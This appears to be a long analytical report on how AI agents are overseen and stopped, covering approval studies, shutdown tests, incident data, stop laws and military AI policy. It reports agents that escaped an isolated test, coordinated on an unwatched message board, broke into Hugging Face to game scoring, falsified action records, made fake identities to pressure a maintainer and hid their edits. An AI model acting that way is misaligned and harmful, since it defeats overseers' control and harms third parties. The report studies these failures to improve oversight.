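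People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the seven actions that went too far. A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on, which included all seven, and approved 46.1% of those seven. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

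The rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11 per person. But this group blocked fewer of the excessive actions overall, even counting those its "never" rules stopped automatically. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing condition after the initial random assignment. People with a "never" rule also didn't see the actions it blocked, so the people who did see those actions may have been more willing to approve them.

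Approving an action outside the task is sometimes reasonable. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Reading private messages to help plan a trip is harder to justify, yet 17 of the 23 people in the rule-writing group who saw that request approved it. People in all three groups still said they felt in control.

Repeated approval can also come from habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The study suggests that requests show whether the user can undo an action. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. An overseer who refuses a request should therefore state what the agent must not do, since rejecting one command may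 not rule out another with the same effect.

Some people stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is. They suggest that "Delete 14 files, including 3 with no backup" would be more useful to a reviewer than the command that deletes them.

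### Short tests with little at stake

The people in Yan's study took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, and risked none of their own money or messages. They might have been more careful with a real bank account, or less careful after six months of harmless requests, as Anthropic's paid coders were after fifty. A company could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse, with a safeguard to keep the action from taking effect.

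The tests of agents were short too. Biyani and colleagues replayed parts of earlier sessions and blocked the commands that models then issued, so nobody saw what a disobedient agent would have done over the next hour. On software-repair tasks, failures to obey rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end. On command-line tasks, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because the model became less likely to treat the requests as suspicious. These trends differ too much to predict whether an agent will obey after seven hours.

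A model may also behave differently, and perhaps better, when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Tests built from benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher on average. Those built from developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of genuine conversations. The results from developers' sessions are therefore probably the better guide to ordinary use, although the judges' scores don't measure whether the tested models suspected a test.

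Perez points out that nobody has measured how often agents resist shutdown in real use, and that many experiments rely on artificial dilemmas. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the rate was roughly 16%, well below the rates in scenarios designed to pressure models.

Most of these tests also begin when the stop order arrives. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. To catch this, researchers would have to let the agent influence whether the order goes out, for instance by having it write the progress reports the overseer relies on.

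## Incidents and usage records of AI agents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and found that in most recorded cases of AI harm, nobody stopped the system while the harm was happening. The database covers every kind of AI system, and agents account for only about a tenth of the incidents Perez analysed.

### What stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

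Perez developed a set of questions from 80 incidents in the database as it stood in May 2026. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently answered the questions for the other 1,400. The first question was whether the AI system was central to the harm, and the answer was yes for 1,213 incidents. The models also recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether someone could have stopped it.

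In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only about 60%. Perez used written rules to settle most disagreements and personally decided those involving agents or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and corrected the answers for five.

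In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system. Perez doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm was over as an interruption. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez classes this as an incident without a stop.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private bodies made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers 34. Real-time technical cut-offs stopped only 32 systems.

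Where nobody had a way to stop the system, the missing element was usually legal authority. In 30 of the 35 incidents involving agents, however, it was the technical capacity to stop them. Only six of those 30 incidents involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, so they seem to offer limited support for building better off switches into coding agents. Perez also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

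Perez's counts also imply that people often had a way to stop an agent and didn't use it. Somebody stopped the agent in 38 of the 120 incidents involving agents. There was no way to stop the agent in 35 of the other 82, which leaves 47 in which somebody could have used a switch or a legal power. The exact split is unreliable because it is hard to tell a missing stop from an unused one. But if the split is roughly right, better stop mechanisms alone would address less than half of the unstopped incidents.

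Only two systems in the set resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. The other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. But Perez's data end two months before the best-documented case of agents escaping their overseers' control.

### Missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

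In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment. Some agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

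Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick the scoring program. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but it still obtained internal data and credentials and copied private code.

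OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
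| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise in early July how significant the message board was. Its responders had linked the board to the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

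The decision on 27 June may have looked more reasonable at the time. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so an alert about suspicious network activity is weaker evidence of a problem there than it would be elsewhere. How much blame the staff deserve also depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, so their coordinating with each other was a sign that the test had gone wrong, whatever they were using the board for.

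### What an unwatched channel is worth

The agents had an opportunity to do harm even though OpenAI could have ended the tests at any point. A stop requires five steps: a monitor raises an alert, somebody reads it, that person recognises the danger, someone with authority orders a stop, and the order works. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds only about 33% of the time. Making the last step perfect would raise that to just 41%.

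A channel that nobody watches doesn't prevent harm during the run, but its records can be useful afterwards. METR relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning to work out what had happened. The transcripts would have been far more useful to Hugging Face if somebody had read a few of them on 10 July.

The agents could also have alerted a human, but METR searched the transcripts and found no attempts to do so. Between three and six agents considered reporting. Some decided that it wasn't part of their task, one noted that there was no user to notify, and none looked for another way to report.

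The agents did consult each other. One asked the message board for permission before emailing a dataset's owner, and complied when another agent vetoed it. Another announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, which was too short for any of them to reply. This resembles command by negation, except that the agents gave the veto to their peers instead of a superior. An agent working unattended should therefore have a named place to report problems, and its overseers should test whether the agent uses it.

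OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The simple formula for scheduling checks assumes a constant fault rate, and this finding undermines that assumption. If agents become more likely to break rules after hours without success, overseers should check more often as a run goes on, especially when the task may be impossible.

Even a monitored channel is less useful if an agent can alter its contents. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' actions. Most of these were small tests of a way to fool the scoring program. OpenAI writes that the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors see, so the two organisations may be describing different records. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, where they often wrote plainly that the attack was outside their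 task.

These findings are unusually uncertain. METR had far too much material to read by hand, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis, and it warns that it couldn't rule out errors or deception. The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software the company uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

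### A stop without knowing whose agents they were

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems without any link to the agents or their overseers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that automated monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

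Safeguards on other AI models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers, which helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A company that expects to investigate misbehaving agents should check beforehand whether its AI tools will process logs of this kind.

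The attack may also have slowed for a reason unrelated to security staff. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. If they reached a limit, that limit may have reduced the damage before any overseer acted, although nobody had set it for that purpose.

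Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but it couldn't stop them from working elsewhere. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents three days later, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off.

By then, agents had also attacked OpenAI. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on another internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain control of an internal service. Ending a run doesn't remove what the agent left behind, so recovery has to include finding and deleting it.

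OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials for internal systems, and created an administrator account. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, though OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason for the delay.

Stopping every copy took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model and closely related models, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. A company needs a list of which agents are running and where before it can be confident that a stop order has reached them all.

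OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if monitoring pages them and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, a page at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond. In July, the lack of a response let the agents continue.

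The new rule will probably interrupt some harmless research. That seems a minor drawback for tests of hacking ability, which OpenAI can usually run again the next day. Interrupting an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records would be harder to justify.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after it knew what the attack looked like. The alert on 27 June reached people who could have acted, and they let the test continue, so earlier detection would have helped only if it had led to a different decision.

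### Three days of unwatched tests in Britain

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, failed to notice similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, deliberately allowed them onto the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

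In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm but warns that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert.

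The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed for about three days, until AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour.

AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. The alert came from a general system that detected unusual data leaving the network, so it depended on an agent doing something that looked suspicious from outside. A network monitor might not flag a false identity on a software website. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope as they happen.

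AISI also acknowledges that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action in AISI's tests. That left little time to redesign a test, but enough to pause one or assign someone to read the logs.

Both organisations had set some tasks that agents couldn't complete as intended. In several of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to succeed. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed. Still, a tool for handing the problem to a person, like the one Chen and colleagues tested, would have given the agents an approved alternative.

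AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. An explicit instruction might have helped, but METR found that OpenAI's agents made great efforts to get around a rule in their instructions. AISI couldn't say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and cautioned that a few events under such specific conditions don't show how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

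### When the channel itself causes the failure

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than staff could keep up with, creating a backlog. The requests were only an extra precaution, but some cars blocked the road while they waited for confirmation.

A small excess of requests can produce a long queue. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute from self-driving cars, and a power cut raises demand to 150. After an hour, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half an hour to reach the front. The staff may have coped easily for months, because on an ordinary day cars in different districts need help for unrelated reasons, whereas the power cut made many cars send requests about the same problem at once.

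Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced these confirmations early in its service, when it was being especially cautious, and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It planned to give cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check in conditions where a wrong decision could cause a collision. The incident shows that Waymo had too little capacity to handle the confirmations its rule required, not that every confirmation was unnecessary.

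Companies with many AI agents could face the same problem. If a shared database goes offline, 50 agents may all ask the same engineer whether to wait or continue. The engineer should be able to answer once for all of them.

### Stops that never reach an incident database

Incident records leave out most of the cases where oversight worked. An engineer who stops an agent before it deletes the wrong branches has no incident to report to a public database. Perez acknowledges that stops that quietly prevent harm are less likely to appear in the data.

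This could greatly distort the recorded success rate. Suppose overseers stop 90 out of 100 dangerous runs before any harm occurs, and the other ten do damage. If one of the stopped runs and five of the harmful ones become public, the recorded success rate will be 17%, when the true rate is 90%. Perez's figure of about 20% is therefore compatible with overseers who usually succeed.

The record can also make oversight look better than it is, because it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. AISI is now checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. The organisations behind the two detailed accounts from July 2026 chose to publish them, and a company with less public attention might not have done so.

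Usage records cover some ordinary cases. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code and how other companies' agents use its models. The median stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. The 45-minute figure had nearly doubled in three months.

Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with hundreds of past sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for newer users. A user who reviews each action before it runs has less need to interrupt, because refusing a request already stops the agent. Experienced users seem to have moved from reviewing each action beforehand to watching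 the agent and interrupting when needed, although they may also have been attempting harder tasks.

People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it technical information it lacked, which accounted for about a third of the interruptions. Most of the interruptions were probably not emergencies. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Much of the traffic on an oversight channel therefore consists of small corrections and questions that no incident database would record.

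Anthropic also looked at actions that agents took through its programming interface, which other companies use to build products. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still 8,000 in every million. Claude classified the actions from limited information, so it could have recorded human involvement where there was none. The study also can't show how many mistakes users failed to notice, which matters more for overnight work than how often they interrupted the agents.

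A user also has to know how to stop the product. The 2025 *AI Agent Index*, which university researchers published in February 2026, examined public information about 30 prominent agents. It found four that could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them once they were running. On some business platforms, the only documented option was to halt every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. An engineer might hesitate to do that over one suspicious agent if the others were working normally. A product may still have an undocumented stop control, but a user who doesn't know about it is unlikely to find it while an agent is causing damage.

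## Laws, standards and the question of who holds the channel

Few laws would require the makers of those products to add a stop control. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding duties or powers to stop something, and none of them fully settles who coordinates a stop, what evidence people must preserve or when the system may start again.

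Counting seven in forty slightly overstates the gap, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. If those count as one, the figure is seven of 28, and twelve of the 28 are international agreements, standards and company policies, most of them voluntary. More importantly, only three of the seven deal with an AI system while it is running. The others mostly let somebody suspend a service or end a licence. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output, but the same system keeps running for everyone else.

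The three laws that deal with running systems are the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share the power and no dedicated institution supports it. In Vietnam, developers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and government agencies can also require a suspension.

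The survey covers only rules written for AI, but governments can also use older powers. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. So officials can often stop an AI system, but they may have to use a law designed for something else.

### Escalators, chemical plants, trains and agents

Perez compares AI agents with three older kinds of machine. An escalator is the easiest to stop, because the danger is visible, anybody may press the button and stopping is usually safe. The main difficulty is getting someone to press it. After the death at the Massachusetts station, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. This suggests that a stop button needs publicity as well as a label, though one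 case can't prove that the campaign worked.

A chemical plant is harder to stop because a sudden halt can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. Trained operators have to shut it down in a set order, much as an engineer has to choose a safe point to halt a database migration. The person who notices the danger may also lack the authority to stop the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one.

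On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the next. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back along the line and lay detonators, small charges that went off under the wheels of a following train. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger, which was in effect a loss-of-link rule.

An AI agent can present all of these difficulties at once, and it may also try to get around the stop. Its work often runs across several companies' machines, so a halt in one place can leave activity running in another. Perez lists six places where somebody could intervene:

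| Place | Who usually controls it | Why a stop there is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other software may carry out instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The agent's program may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
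| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and logs may be lost |

Suppose the engineer's agent has told an email service to notify 5,000 customers about the migration, and the model provider then cuts the agent off. The agent can't plan anything new, but the email service keeps sending. The engineer has to cancel that job separately with the email service, which is a third company. No instrument in the survey provides for a halt at several of these places at once, and none in force covers the servers running a deployed agent, the processors or the power supply.

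### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as some that companies use for hiring or for running critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a person overseeing such a system must have a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" for interrupting it, and the system must then "come to a halt in a safe state".

The Act doesn't define a safe state, and a machine that has been stopped and shut down isn't necessarily in one. Before the 2013 railway disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, an engineer had parked a train of crude oil on a slope for the night, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. But that locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, which slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, where the derailment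 and fire killed 47 people.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain Article 14 and companies' duty to suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk.

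Even after 2027, Article 14 probably won't cover the engineer's coding agent, because tidying a codebase isn't one of the high-risk uses. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model underneath. The European Commission can require the model's provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would be a drastic response to one agent deleting the wrong branches.

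### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed one. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a safeguard against AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. In October, Perez listed it among proposals that had not become law.

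The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would cover powerful AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Qualifying incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department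 would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

The bill deals with evidence and verification better than the laws in Perez's survey, but it sets no conditions for restarting a system and no time limit on an order. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means simulating attacks to find flaws. The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't cover it, even though the agents had escaped the test environment. Excluding only harm that stays inside the test environment would close this gap.

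The fines may also be too small to deter the largest developers. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, more than fourteen times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than it paid in fines. The government could still ask a court to intervene.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a different doubt, that capable models may resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. This is less of a problem if a model runs only on its developer's servers, which the developer can switch off, but much harder to deal with once copies exist elsewhere. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can close its own service but can't recall the copies, which puts it in much the same position as Robert Morris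 after he released his worm in 1988.

### Whether a required stop works

Specialists have called for more than either text requires. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues make interruptibility one of ten principles for managing agents. The principle covers reversing an agent's actions as well as shutting it down by a means it doesn't control. Article 14 does require that an overseer be able to "override or reverse the output" of a high-risk system. A bank employee can reverse a refused loan simply by approving it, but the authority to reverse a deletion is useless without a backup.

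More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of leading AI companies, so it is good evidence of what specialists consider sound practice. But it is not binding, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind their ten principles varies considerably in maturity. They also note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which can make the oversight hard for people to verify. A law that gives a human overseer a stop button may achieve little if that person relies on another model to know when to press it.

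Rules like these show what authorities expect, but not whether the stops work. Pilots must break off an unstable landing approach and go around. They know how to do it, but according to a figure Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. A stop can also work as designed and still fail the people who use it. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so, and about thirteen people climbed out onto the track.

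An inspector can confirm from the documentation that an agent has a stop button, but to find out whether it works, someone has to press it during a realistic task, time how long every process takes to end and check that nothing restarts. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a company policy from 2022, requires developers to state how long a rollback takes to reach every part of a system. A law could go further by requiring regular drills and published results.

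### Whether a company may switch off the military's AI

A working stop mechanism gives power to whoever controls it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, settles part of the question of who holds that power over the US military's AI systems. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects these policies to become contract terms.

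The rule covers what a company is able to do as well as what it does. A promise not to use a remote off switch probably wouldn't satisfy it, because the company would still have the switch.

The case for the rule is strongest in combat. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that dependence on single vendors left American forces exposed. If a ship's crew relies on a model to tell incoming missiles from civilian aircraft, a company that withdraws the model without warning could get the crew killed. The company can't see what the ship is facing, and voters can't remove its executives. An enemy could also steal access to a remote off switch.

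The case for letting developers withdraw a model is that they are often the first to learn of its faults. Suppose a developer discovers that an update makes its model mistake ambulances for military trucks. If the company controls the model, it may be able to restore the previous version within minutes. Under NSPM-11 it would need the government's approval, which could take hours if officials had to consult several commands, and every copy would have the fault in the meantime. Commanders could stop using the model themselves, but only after somebody told them about the problem.

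Companies may also want to withdraw a model because they object to how the government uses it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says observers largely saw the rule on ending contracts as a response to a legal battle involving the Pentagon. Elected officials have a better claim than company executives to decide how the armed forces act within the law, but a company's refusal can be a useful check if officials go beyond it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

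A fault in the system and a disagreement over how it is used need different treatment. For faults, a contract could require the developer to report them at once and could pre-approve a return to the last tested version unless a commander objects. In a disagreement, the developer could give the military enough notice to change suppliers. That would protect troops from suddenly losing the system without forcing the developer to supply it indefinitely.

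The AI Kill Switch Act would complicate this, because it would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and has no exemption for military ones. A company might comply with both by running the military's copy separately, with a shutdown switch that also needs a government official's consent.

### An order about foreign nationals that cut off everyone

A week after President Trump signed NSPM-11, the government itself caused the sudden loss of an AI service. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with added filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

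The order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models on 12 June came from the Commerce Department and covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic couldn't single out foreign users, American users lost access too, including people who had been using Mythos 5 to defend networks.

A withdrawal like this can also cut off agents in the middle of their work. An agent that loses its model can't judge whether to stop, wait or continue, because the model made its decisions. A loss-of-link rule that depends on the agent's judgement would therefore fail. If the engineer's migration had been half finished, ordinary software would have had to complete the current batch or restore the old layout.

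It is hard to judge whether the order was justified. The government cited a demonstrated way around the filters but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent and set out in law.

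Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass, but no AI law had set out these steps. Aviation has a clearer process for restoring service. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in 2019, and in 2020 it published the corrections each plane needed before it could fly again.

A narrower stop would have needed preparation. Anthropic could have collected proof of nationality from every user in advance, but that would have intruded on their privacy and created a valuable target for thieves, for an order that might never have come. Controls that can suspend one account or one type of request would be less intrusive. They wouldn't have satisfied this order, but they would suit one aimed at a particular danger.

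Perez proposes that emergency orders should identify the activity they target, limit disruption to other users, give reasons and set conditions for resuming service. The orders would lapse after a short period unless officials showed they were still necessary. These requirements are sensible and would also help a company decide whether to withdraw its own model.

Perez would also require every party that controls part of an agent's operation to maintain a way to stop it. That makes a complete stop more likely, but it gives impostors more people to imitate. In one case Perez recounts, an agent obeyed a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights. It should have had a way to check who was giving the order, such as the digital signatures in Biyani and colleagues' tests.
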